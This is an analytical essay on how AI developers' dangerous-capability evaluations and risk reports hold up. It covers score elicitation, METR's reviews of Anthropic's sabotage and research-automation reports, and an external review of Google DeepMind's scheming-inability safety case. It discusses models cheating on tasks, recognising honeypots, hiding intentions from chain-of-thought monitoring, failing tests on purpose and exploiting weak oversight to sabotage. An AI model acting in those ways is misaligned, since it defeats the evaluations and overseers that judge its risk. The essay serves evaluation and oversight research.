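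The protocol questions supported OpenAI's case better. No model reached the experts' consensus score of 54%. Only one version of o3, which could browse the web and had not been trained to refuse, matched or beat the median expert's score of 42%. Stein-Perlman therefore slightly overstates the results in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* by writing that o3 matched or clearly beat the experts on three of the four biology tests.

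### Counting the best attempt instead of the only one

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, changed much more. METR wrote the test's research engineering tasks, which take a skilled person two to eight hours. A score of 0 means the model did no better than the starting solution it was given, and 1 means it matched an expert. According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15, based on one attempt per task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on 9 May, gives 0.73.

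This can happen without any change to the model. Suppose a hypothetical model scores 0.9 on one attempt in five and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.18. If it gets eight attempts and only the best one counts, it has an 83% chance of scoring 0.9 at least once, and its expected score rises to 0.75.

Which score is more useful depends on whether the user can recognise the best attempt. On RE-Bench this is easy, because every attempt gets a numerical score. In open-ended research, choosing the best of eight results might take an expert days. But a hacker usually knows at once whether an attack has worked, and can keep trying if it hasn't. Stein-Perlman argues that allowing several attempts is more realistic for AI research too, and quotes an earlier Anthropic plan to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries. Anthropic reasoned that a model with a 10% success rate could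 probably be improved quite easily.

Developers don't score every test by the same rule. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists three rules in OpenAI's testing. Hacking puzzles counted as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, while tests of AI self-improvement often allowed only one attempt. For multiple-choice biology questions, OpenAI took the consensus of the model's 32 answers. Each rule may suit its test, but readers can't compare scores produced under different rules.

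Even with the higher score, Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached either of the company's critical capability levels for AI research, which are its thresholds for stronger safeguards. Google also sets alert thresholds well below those levels, and it reported reaching only the one for help with hacking. Google may well have been right about the critical levels, because short tasks with a clear score leave out much of what researchers do. But if a score of 0.73 was compatible with safety, Google's conclusion can't have depended on the original 0.15, which was low mostly because of the scoring rule.

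In an older case, rescoring changed the conclusion. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five stages of making a biological weapon. Experts with GPT-4 did better at all five stages and students at three, but OpenAI reported no statistically significant effect. Lawrence Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), objected that OpenAI had treated the stages as five unrelated hypotheses, which made the threshold for significance five times stricter. The effect is significant when the stages are added together as parts of one task.

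Statisticians use such corrections because five independent tests at the usual 5% level have about a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm. But Chan is right that the question was whether GPT-4 helped with the whole task, which needs only one test. A cautious reader might still worry that choosing to test the total after seeing the data can also produce a significant result. A significant effect may also be small, and better scores on a study's tasks are still far from a working weapon.

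### The same model in other testers' hands

Anthropic ran four RE-Bench tasks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and reported an average score of 0.24, "well below human performance". According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic's score for the previous model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was 0.21. METR had earlier got 0.51 from that model on the same tasks. The difference between METR's and Anthropic's scores for the older model was about ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

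Anthropic had warned in the card that its infrastructure differed from METR's, so the scores were "not directly comparable". That warning is fair, and the infrastructure might fully explain the difference in scores. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but he allows that there could be a good reason for the difference and mainly wants to know what it was.

Anthropic's conclusion holds either way. A score of 0.51 is also far below an expert's, and the company had other evidence that the model couldn't do a junior researcher's job. On 42 difficult software problems, for example, it succeeded 23% of the time, against a threshold of 50%. The disagreement matters more for results near a threshold. In another test, the model had to write a program that removes near-duplicate entries from a file. It passed 4 of 30 trials, and 6 would have reached Anthropic's threshold of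 20%. Anthropic acknowledged that this was close. If the same infrastructure held the model back here, slightly better tools might have helped it reach the threshold.

Meta's hacking tests are the most extreme case. Stein-Perlman reports that when other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Because of this, he argues that Meta's tests couldn't rule out dangerous ability, though he thinks the model didn't have it. The tests are now old and are weak evidence of how Meta tests its current models.

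Developers could reasonably cite that last judgement, because a badly run test can still lead to the right answer, especially when the model is weak in general and other tests agree. OpenAI also said in the o3 card that its evaluations were only a "lower bound" on what the models could do. But a safety conclusion needs an upper bound, which can be much higher, as the jump from 5% to 100% shows.

### 62.7% or 99.9% on the same puzzles

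A 2026 dispute about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra concerned a claim about the model's capability, where a high score benefits the developer. The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of puzzle games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees and what it can remember. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it decides to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, and it condenses long sessions instead of leaving the model to manage with its notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort:

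| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory affected Astra's score far more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The best Provider Adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

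OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The results table compares this with 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In a footnote, OpenAI explains that it ran Astra with its own harness, "which changes two settings to better match real-world performance". Readers have to infer that the other models didn't get those settings.

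OpenAI knew how much the two settings could matter, because five weeks earlier its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that changing them raised Sol's score on the public puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3%. If the settings had helped by the same proportion on the puzzles used for the official scores, Sol's 7.8% would have become about 22%. That is a rough guess, but it is a better comparison for Astra's 99.9% than the figure OpenAI printed.

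ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the "apples-to-apples" comparison between companies' models, because every model gets the same minimal interface. On that basis, Astra's 62.7% is the score to compare with Sol's 7.8%. This is still a large improvement, and ARC Prize called it a step change. But Astra missed more than a third of the available score, so it saturated the benchmark only with OpenAI's settings. ARC Prize also declined to call Astra an artificial general intelligence, and had said when it launched the benchmark that saturating it wouldn't prove that.

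TNW's launch coverage still repeated the mismatched comparison, setting 99.9% against 7.8% without mentioning the harnesses, as the outlet admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The article also notes that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness Nvidia built, so the 30.2% in OpenAI's table was a poor guide to what that model could do with help.

OpenAI does have a good case for its own settings. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI argued that its models therefore had to work out the game again after each move, which doesn't happen in ChatGPT or in Codex, its coding tool. A test with the product's usual settings is more informative for a customer deciding what to buy. ARC Prize accepts this as a separate question, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*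 now includes results from both harnesses.

The higher score is also more relevant to safety, because an attacker will use whatever software works best. A developer that corrects its harness when a puzzle score looks too low should do the same for a hacking or biology test. OpenAI's staff investigated Sol's puzzle scores because they were "puzzled" by them, since the model had done well at much harder things. But a low score on a biology test is good news for a company that wants to release a model, so its staff have less reason to suspect a mistake and may check less thoroughly. Errors that make a model look safer can therefore go uncorrected more often, even if everyone involved is honest.

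### The results nobody rechecked

These cases can't show how often published scores are wrong, because they came to light only when somebody thought a result looked odd or important and checked it. Stein-Perlman picked his examples of bad elicitation by hand, and says that public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis. If critics mostly recheck suspicious results, the share of rechecked results that fail will be much higher than the share that would fail if every result were rechecked.

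A more systematic check by Epoch AI found little wrong with developers' reported scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. GPT-5's reported score was 85.7%, and Epoch's own test gave 84.5%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the scores were 86.4% and 84.8%, and for Mistral Large, Epoch's score was higher than the developer's. Across eight models, the developers' scores averaged less than one point above Epoch's, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The margins of error were wide enough that the comparison could have missed an error of about four points on any one model, but not one as large as Meta's.

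GPQA is easy to repeat, however, because its questions are multiple choice and a model needs no special tools to answer them. Companies also want to do well on it, so Epoch was looking for inflated scores. In dangerous-capability tests, poor elicitation has the opposite effect and makes a dangerous model look weak. These tests often use private questions and versions of the model without refusal training, which most outsiders can't get, so many such errors may never be discovered. An independent tester with that access could rerun a few randomly chosen tests from each system card, which would give the first fair estimate of how often the published scores can be reproduced.

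## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, the non-profit that tested Mythos 5, published reviews of three Anthropic risk documents between October 2025 and May 2026, after reading material that Anthropic had not made public. People who audit a system card or repeat one of its tests usually can't see such material. In the May review, METR agreed with Anthropic that a risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic's report hadn't shown this.

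### Rating the argument separately from the answer

The reviews began with a pilot. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a report for Anthropic on whether its models might commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a misaligned model takes by itself and that contribute to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low, but not fully negligible. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted draft, an internal critique of it and sample data from its alignment tests, and answered its questions in writing and on calls.

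METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rated each major claim in three ways:

- Adequacy of information: whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly, or left ambiguities that a little more information would have settled.
- Analytical rigor: whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether Anthropic was as confident as the evidence allowed.
- Agreement: whether METR believed the claim was strongly supported, by evidence in the report or from anywhere else.

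Because the agreement rating can draw on outside evidence, a badly argued claim can still get an "agree".

METR's access to private material led to a correction that readers of the published report could not have prompted. METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Such pressure might have taught the model to keep bad intentions out of that text. Anthropic first replied, in a private questionnaire, that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

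### From "rigorous enough" to "inadequate"

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, covered the same kind of risk from Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) followed in May. It examined whether Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). Counting the ratings in each review gives:

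| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims rated | 16 | 15 | 5 |
| Significant problems with rigor | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Significant problems with information | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| METR agreed | 14 | 9 | 4 |
| METR mostly agreed | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| METR was uncertain | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The columns aren't fully comparable. In October, METR rated a report that Anthropic had already revised in response to METR's criticisms. An earlier draft of that review had listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 and 9. In March, METR rated the report as first received. In May, it assumed that Anthropic would make two corrections, one of which removed a significant problem with information. The increase from 3 to 8 problems with rigor therefore probably exaggerates how much Anthropic's reasoning deteriorated.

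However, METR's overall verdicts became less favorable with each review. In October, it thought the evidence for the most important parts of the report was "rigorous enough in total to support the key conclusion". In March it still agreed with the conclusion, but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. By May it thought the report's evidence was inadequate.

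This is partly because Anthropic was running out of tests its models would fail. In the pilot report, it could argue that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes. METR found no significant problem with that claim, but warned that Anthropic would need harder and more realistic tests to show that future models couldn't do such tasks reliably.

In March, METR objected that Anthropic had too little evidence for an upper bound on what Opus 4.6 could do. The main evidence was a small staff survey, which METR didn't think would reliably catch dangerous new abilities. Anthropic had also made few falsifiable predictions about long tasks.

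METR's other main objection was about evaluation awareness. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios, including honeypots, which are staged opportunities for a model to misbehave. METR expected that models could recognise these as artificial, so good behaviour in them was weak evidence unless Anthropic also studied how often the model noticed and how that changed its behaviour. In METR's own tasks, Opus 4.6 had cheated in 19 runs, compared with 5 for the previous model, although METR had not checked the two models in the same way. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

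### How the case came to depend on sixteen employees

In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, which covers four kinds of catastrophic risk. One is that AI models automate research so fully that technology advances dangerously fast. This could shift power between countries or let models with dangerous goals use new technology to cause enormous harm.

Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", the lowest of its four ratings. It rated two of the other risks "very low but not negligible" and the last "low", with substantial uncertainty.

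The argument is that Opus 4.6 can't do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, so it can't automate AI research as a whole. Anthropic uses AI research as an early proxy for other fields, so the model presumably can't automate those either, and the risk of catastrophe is therefore very low.

Anthropic listed five pieces of evidence about the model's abilities. Its system card for Opus 4.6 gives more detail on most of them.

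| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 | Level set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 45 hard software problems | 21.24 solved on average | Below 22.5, but for a lower threshold |
| Research tests, suite 1 | Saturated, or nearly, on most tasks | Passed on most tasks |
| Research tests, suite 2 | 0.61 | A score below 0.6 would have ruled the ability out |
| Survey of 16 staff | None believed the model met the threshold | None |
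| Pace of progress across models | Fairly steady, with "low confidence" | None given |

Only the software problems produced a score on the safe side of a preset threshold, and the margin was little more than one problem. Anthropic used them to check for a lower level of ability that it had already planned for, so they couldn't support the claim about researchers. Neither suite of research tests was still useful for ruling out the ability. In one task, Opus 4.6 used experimental tools to make low-level code run 427 times faster. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need 40 hours to make it 300 times faster.

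In the system card, Anthropic acknowledged that its decision rested "primarily" on the survey. It called the case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and put Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone" where its distance from the threshold was unclear.

Anthropic used milder words in the same month's Risk Report, describing the threshold as "not as straightforward to rule out as it was for past models". In the executive summary, it called the model "far from" being able to fully automate research, but it began the main discussion with the more cautious "not at (or very close to)" that point.

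Part of this difference is reasonable. The system card is about replacing an entry-level researcher, and the Risk Report is about automating research entirely, which is much harder, so a model could be near the first level and still far from the second. But Anthropic presented very little evidence about how far apart the two levels are, and the survey covered only the entry-level job.

### What the staff were asked, and what they answered

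The survey asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, with better scaffolding (the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks). Anthropic deliberately included people in infrastructure and maintenance roles as well as enthusiastic users, whose work might be unusually easy to automate.

Five people initially thought such a replacement was likely or already possible, and Anthropic contacted all of them. The table compares the first answers, published in the system card, with METR's description of the result after these conversations.

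| Answer | At first | After follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (under 50%) | 11 | 15 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

The Risk Report states, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five participants had never directly said so. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, and the person may well have agreed with the others, but Anthropic had counted its own interpretation as the person's answer. METR (2026) considered this a significant issue with how Anthropic had presented the evidence.

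The count of zero has a problem beyond leaving out that one person. Anthropic had good reason to question some of the five, whose answers seemed inconsistent. For example, someone might expect the model to replace a researcher soon but doubt that it could handle week-long tasks even with human help. But if respondents misunderstood the question, some of the 11 who answered "unlikely" could have misunderstood it too, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold than Anthropic meant. Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied a higher risk, so the follow-up could lower the count but could not find people who had wrongly answered "unlikely".

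People may also be more reluctant to give an alarming answer in a conversation with a colleague than in a survey. METR considered this a minor issue. It had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, although it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

The survey's wording may have influenced the first answers as well. Its title included ASL-4, Anthropic's label for a stronger set of safeguards, and staff read in the introduction that their answers would help rule that level in or out. The key question appeared under a heading about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months, so anyone unsure how to answer could tell what Anthropic expected. METR also rated these issues as minor.

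Anthropic also left the word "modest" out of the Risk Report's description of the survey, which asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding. This slightly overstates the result, because someone who doubts that modest improvements would be enough might still think a large effort could succeed.

Anthropic had published much of this itself. The system card includes the 11, 3 and 2, and also reports that staff contacted the five. In March, METR had used those figures to argue that "0 of 16" somewhat overstated the result in the sabotage report. But readers who saw only the short version could not have known that five of the 16 had first answered the other way. The marketing site SmarterX, for instance, told its readers that none of the 16 believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

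### Why sixteen noes can't show that a risk is very low

Even if all 16 people had answered "unlikely" without prompting, the survey couldn't have established Anthropic's conclusion. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 40%.

If all 16 respondents believed the chance was 1%, they would all tick the lowest box, and they would do the same if they all believed it was 40%. The likelihood ratio between these two possibilities is 1, so the survey gives no reason to prefer one over the other. It can be evidence against the respondents thinking replacement is more likely than not, but that is much weaker than evidence that they think the chance is "very low".

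Asking more people wouldn't fix this. All 16 staff were judging the same model, so even if each was right that the chance is at most 40%, it could still be 40%. Multiplying 0.4 by itself 16 times gives less than one in two million, but that would be the chance of 16 independent events all happening. METR did want a larger sample, though its more important suggestion was to add an option such as "<1% chance" or let people enter any percentage.

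A finer scale would help only if the answers were well calibrated, meaning that things people call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. METR's randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's survey answers about AI's effects on their own work. Anthropic's staff also gave widely varying answers, estimating that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%. Some of that range must reflect differences between their jobs, but they probably weren't all measuring the same thing accurately.

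In the Risk Report, Anthropic attributed the low risk of catastrophe to the model's limited abilities, so the uncertainty about those abilities carries over to the conclusion. Anthropic could have argued instead that even a fairly high chance of the model replacing an entry-level researcher would mean a very low chance of catastrophe. Junior staff don't do all of a company's research, and many other things would have to go wrong first. That argument would be sensible, but it would need evidence about those other failures.

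Another gap METR found in the argument is that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a dangerous acceleration. For example, a model might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results, while people still choose what to study. If the automated work had taken up 90% of a team's time (an invented figure) and now took almost none, the team could work up to ten times faster, though a shortage of computing power would reduce the gain. AI progress could then become dangerously fast even if the model wasn't a "drop-in replacement" for any researcher.

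Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry apply to models that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. Anthropic concluded that its models met neither condition, but most of its evidence concerned full automation. The only evidence aimed directly at acceleration was its tracking of progress from one model to the next, and Anthropic had low confidence in that. The median respondent thought Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity. This estimate is probably unreliable, for the reasons METR gives, but if it were right, it would count against Anthropic's conclusion.

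METR also wanted an argument for the assumption that AI research is an early proxy for other fields. It thought the assumption was likely correct, but Anthropic had offered no comparison with fields such as biology or hacking, and METR lacked the expertise to investigate those fields itself.

Given these gaps, METR was "uncertain" whether Anthropic's claim about full automation was enough to consider the risk low.

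### A conclusion METR accepted for other reasons

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but it thought the evidence presented in the report was "inadequate to establish this." METR said it would "likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had to rely only on the evidence in the original report.

METR changed its mind because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had been using the model for months without credible reports of it automating any important field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared an analysis of how staff used the model, results from a capability index and examples of the model's mistakes. METR called this private material meaningful additional evidence of lower risk, but still needed its own tests and the record of public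 use to conclude that the risk was very low.

The record of public use is good evidence against full automation, because if a publicly available model could run a research laboratory, somebody would probably have noticed within three months. It is weaker evidence against a large acceleration inside one AI company, because the company might not tell anyone. METR's wording is consistent with this difference. It accepted a claim about automating research, but remained unsure whether ruling out full automation was enough.

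This evidence also came too late to justify Anthropic's decision in February, because a developer can't have three months of safe public use to point to before it releases a model. If Opus 4.6 had been more capable than Anthropic thought, the survey could have produced the same result, and everyone would have found out during the months of public use. METR's review therefore supports the conclusion as of May, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had adequate grounds for it when it published the report.

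This distinction is easy to miss in METR's own ratings. METR marks the main conclusion "Agree" and rates the problems with rigor only "significant". It reserves "critical" for problems serious enough to make it disagree with a report's key conclusion, and has never used that rating in these reviews. METR explained that without the outside evidence, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information and rated some of the same issues as critical if the answers weren't good enough. A flaw can therefore get a milder label because other evidence supports the conclusion. Only METR's written verdict, not the table, shows whether the report proved its case.

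### One reviewer, with the developer's permission

METR's reviews cover only Anthropic's documents, so they can't show whether Anthropic argues better or worse than OpenAI or Google. It would be unfair to treat Anthropic as the worst offender just because it allowed an outside review. No second reviewer rated the same claims, and other experts might have been stricter about the survey or more relaxed about evaluation awareness.

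METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked each review before publication. Anthropic removed nothing from the October and May reviews. In the March review, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from the previous model. METR said this didn't matter to its main conclusions.

For the March and May reviews, Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. A company with that power could block unfavourable reviews, making the published ones more favourable than a fair sample. METR was free to tell people that a review was under way, which gave some protection because they could then have asked what had happened to it. Anthropic did not veto the May review, which was unfavourable. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information.

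METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, but it discloses in its *Featured Research* that Anthropic and other companies have given it access to models and free use of them. A reviewer that depends on a company's cooperation has some reason to be gentle, and it has to trust much of what the company tells it. For the October review, METR wanted to interview staff to check Anthropic's written answers, but had interviewed only one person when it published. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had effectively gone into newer models.

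The review process was slow compared with the pace of new models. METR officially began the last review on 6 March and published it on 8 May. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which was more capable than Opus 4.6. METR stated that its verdict didn't apply to Mythos Preview, so by publication the review no longer covered Anthropic's most powerful system.

### What Anthropic changed, and what it relied on next

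In early March, Anthropic revised its February sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in response to METR's comments. METR then removed two significant and six minor issues from its list, but not the complaint about "0 of 16".

METR expected Anthropic to revise the February Risk Report to state that one respondent had never directly answered and to restore the word "modest". It wrote an updated review that assumed both changes. The changes would make the account of the survey accurate, but they wouldn't add an answer below "under 50%" or any information about acceleration. METR reached the same verdict on the evidence in both versions of its review.

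Anthropic then broadened its evidence. Its June card for Mythos 5 includes a capability index, a sample of failures and measures of research speed, all similar to what it had shown METR privately for Opus 4.6. The card also includes some of the outside evidence, in the form of METR's assessment of the new model.

The June case was stronger because readers could check several kinds of evidence against each other, and because the index addressed acceleration more directly than the survey had. But the case still depended heavily on the judgement of staff who had used the model.

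By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from automated research to "low" in its new Risk Report, up from "very low" in February's, according to a news report on Webull. Anthropic still judged that its models fell short of the threshold for extra safeguards, but it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company also saw signs that its models' ability to do research was accelerating, and that it had raised its separate rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

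The August wording was closer to what the evidence could support. METR had objected in May that Anthropic's argument overlooked acceleration, and in August Anthropic reported signs of it. The February conclusion may still have been right, since it was about an older and weaker model.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, had the authority to request an outside review of the August report. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so, and thought it should at least request one next time.

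## An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

METR depended on Anthropic's cooperation for its reviews, but anyone can review a safety argument that a developer has published in full. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one in May 2025, a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It concerns scheming, in which a misaligned model covertly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. Showing that a model has no such goals is very hard, so the paper makes an inability argument, like the one in the cyber template.

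### The argument in two statements

The top claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Two statements support it:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth (skill at acting without its overseers noticing) and basic situational awareness (the ability to work out and use facts about its own deployment).
2. The model lacks at least one of these abilities.

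The conclusion follows if both statements are true. Phuong and colleagues based the first on published research and their own reasoning about how a model might sabotage code, research or decisions. For the second, they ran five tests of stealth and eleven of awareness. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed two tests of each kind, by Google's count.

Because the model has to lack only one of the two abilities, the argument can still hold if the judgement about the other is wrong. Suppose that, after seeing the test results, a reader is 70% sure that the model lacks stealth and 70% sure that it lacks awareness (invented figures). If errors in the two judgements are independent, the chance that the model has both abilities is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, so the reader can be 91% sure that it lacks at least one. If a single problem, such as the model failing on purpose, could have spoiled both sets of tests, the figure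 could be as low as 70%.

### Six reviewers, one day a week

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., April 2026) describes a review by six people who each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. They worked from published documents. Google DeepMind clarified what the top claim meant before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The team used Assurance 2.0, which co-author Robin Bloomfield had helped to create.

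The reviewers first studied the method. Each then read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. Over the next six weeks, they checked its scope and logic, drew up a model of the system it seemed to describe, and identified four ways an AI model used inside Google could cause severe harm. They also assessed the test results, looked for counter-examples, and wrote three counter-cases.

It is hard to tell how much those six weeks added. After the first reading, the team already thought the case was incomplete, and at least one member had noted many of the problems that the later steps developed. Members with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted more. Every member had studied the method the week before, so the first reading doesn't show how many problems ordinary readers would spot. The paper doesn't include the full list of the team's initial doubts, so outsiders can't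 count how many problems the later steps added.

When the reviewers went back to that list at the end, they found a few significant doubts that the structured work had not developed. One was that the safety case treats scheming as something a model either can or can't do, when a model might be partly capable of it. Another was that an argument about the model's inability seemed to depend heavily on human oversight.

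The structured steps seem to have helped most by making vague doubts specific. A reader might suspect that the evidence for a premise is thin, but would have to follow the references to learn that "expert consensus" means two sources. Barrett and colleagues also say that with closer contact they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found early, and asked for the missing information. A reviewer may therefore need less than four person-months to reach a verdict, though explaining it to the developer might take that long.

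### Which harm, and which system?

Phuong and colleagues didn't define "severe harm". Google DeepMind had written in another paper that society should decide which harms count as severe. That is a reasonable view, but nobody can check a claim that a system won't cause severe harm without a definition. The reviewers defined severe harm as a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or causes thousands of casualties.

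The safety case is almost as unclear about the system. It covers "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, who maintain products such as Search, Chrome and Android. It also doesn't specify whether "the model" includes the tools, memory and safeguards around it.

The reviewers filled this gap with a model of 11 components, including the people who assign and approve the AI's work. They described the language model as the only component that Google had tested. That is an overstatement, because Google's testers gave Gemini software to help it plan and act, and the reviewers also describe it as running as an agent in the awareness tests. Elsewhere they write that the tests "mainly" examined the base model, which is fairer. Their concern is still reasonable, because a deployed system might have access to memories of earlier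 sessions or confidential details in its instructions, which would give it information about its situation without it having to work anything out.

The top claim is also broader than the argument for it. Phuong and colleagues mostly discuss harm from scheming, but the claim covers any severe harm from a misaligned model. They also word the claim more strongly than their abstract, using "could not" instead of "almost certainly incapable". The reviewers understood that the broad wording was deliberate, because Google DeepMind assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, the claim needs good evidence about oversight.

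### The comparison with human employees

Phuong and colleagues assume that people working under normal oversight can't cause severe harm. If that is right, a model under similar oversight could cause such harm only if it were exceptionally good at hiding what it was doing. They label the evidence for this premise "threat modelling and examples" in their diagram.

The reviewers found no formal threat modelling, worked examples or case studies that supported the claim. The closest thing was a short paragraph. It says that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their company, and infers that an AI model would need comparable skill. Barrett and colleagues call this an "intuitive analogy".

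The analogy works only if oversight has been good enough to stop people from causing severe harm, companies supervise AI at least as closely as they supervise people, and AI resembles people in the ways that matter for supervision. Phuong and colleagues had themselves listed reasons to doubt the last two conditions. For example, a company might save money by checking an AI model's work less carefully, or the model might act too fast for anyone to intervene.

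The premise is somewhat plausible, since employees rarely seem to ruin their companies on purpose. But this could be because few employees have that goal, and the safety case is about a model that does. The historical record is good evidence about oversight only if a fair number of employees tried to cause severe harm and failed, which Phuong and colleagues don't show.

The premise about awareness has a similar weakness. Neither of the two sources behind the "expert consensus" establishes how much awareness a model would need to cause severe harm. One of them also describes ways AI could go wrong without any situational awareness.

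### Can an accident rebut a claim about sabotage?

The reviewers offered two main counter-examples to the premise about oversight, both cases where faulty software caused large losses without anyone needing to hide anything. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

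Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so it doesn't qualify. CrowdStrike's outage does meet their definition, and it contradicts the premise as Phuong and colleagues worded it, because the wording isn't limited to deliberate harm and "cannot" allows no exceptions.

However, their argument could work with a narrower premise, that people who *try* to cause severe harm will fail unless they are exceptionally stealthy. An accident can't refute this, because nobody was trying to cause harm. The accident also doesn't show how many other dangerous changes the company's checks had stopped. Someone who wanted to cause the same outage would have had to know in advance which fault would get through those checks.

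The accidents are still relevant to sabotage. Someone who checks an update sees the code but usually not its author's motives, so a deliberate copy of CrowdStrike's fault would probably have passed too. Finding the culprit afterwards wouldn't have undone the damage. A saboteur in that position would mostly need to know where the checks were weak, which is closer to situational awareness than to stealth. The outage therefore weakens the claim that a model needs both abilities, but doesn't refute it. The reviewers set out to find direct rebuttals but describe the result more cautiously, as evidence that "pressures" the premise.

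Phuong and colleagues acknowledged that a model might also get far more chances than an employee to make harmful changes. If each change had a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through (an invented figure), at least one of 1,000 independent attempts would succeed about 63% of the time. Hundreds of failed attempts would normally expose a saboteur, but perhaps not if each one looked like an ordinary bug.

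The reviewers mention a better example only briefly, in an appendix. The French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader hid huge unauthorised bets from its controls. He broke the rules deliberately and caused a loss well above the reviewers' threshold, although he wasn't trying to lose money. He had to hide the bets, which supports the idea that stealth matters. But the example would count against the safety case if his skill at concealment was below the top human level, and the reviewers don't examine whether it was.

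### Moderate support for the narrow claim, weak for the broad one

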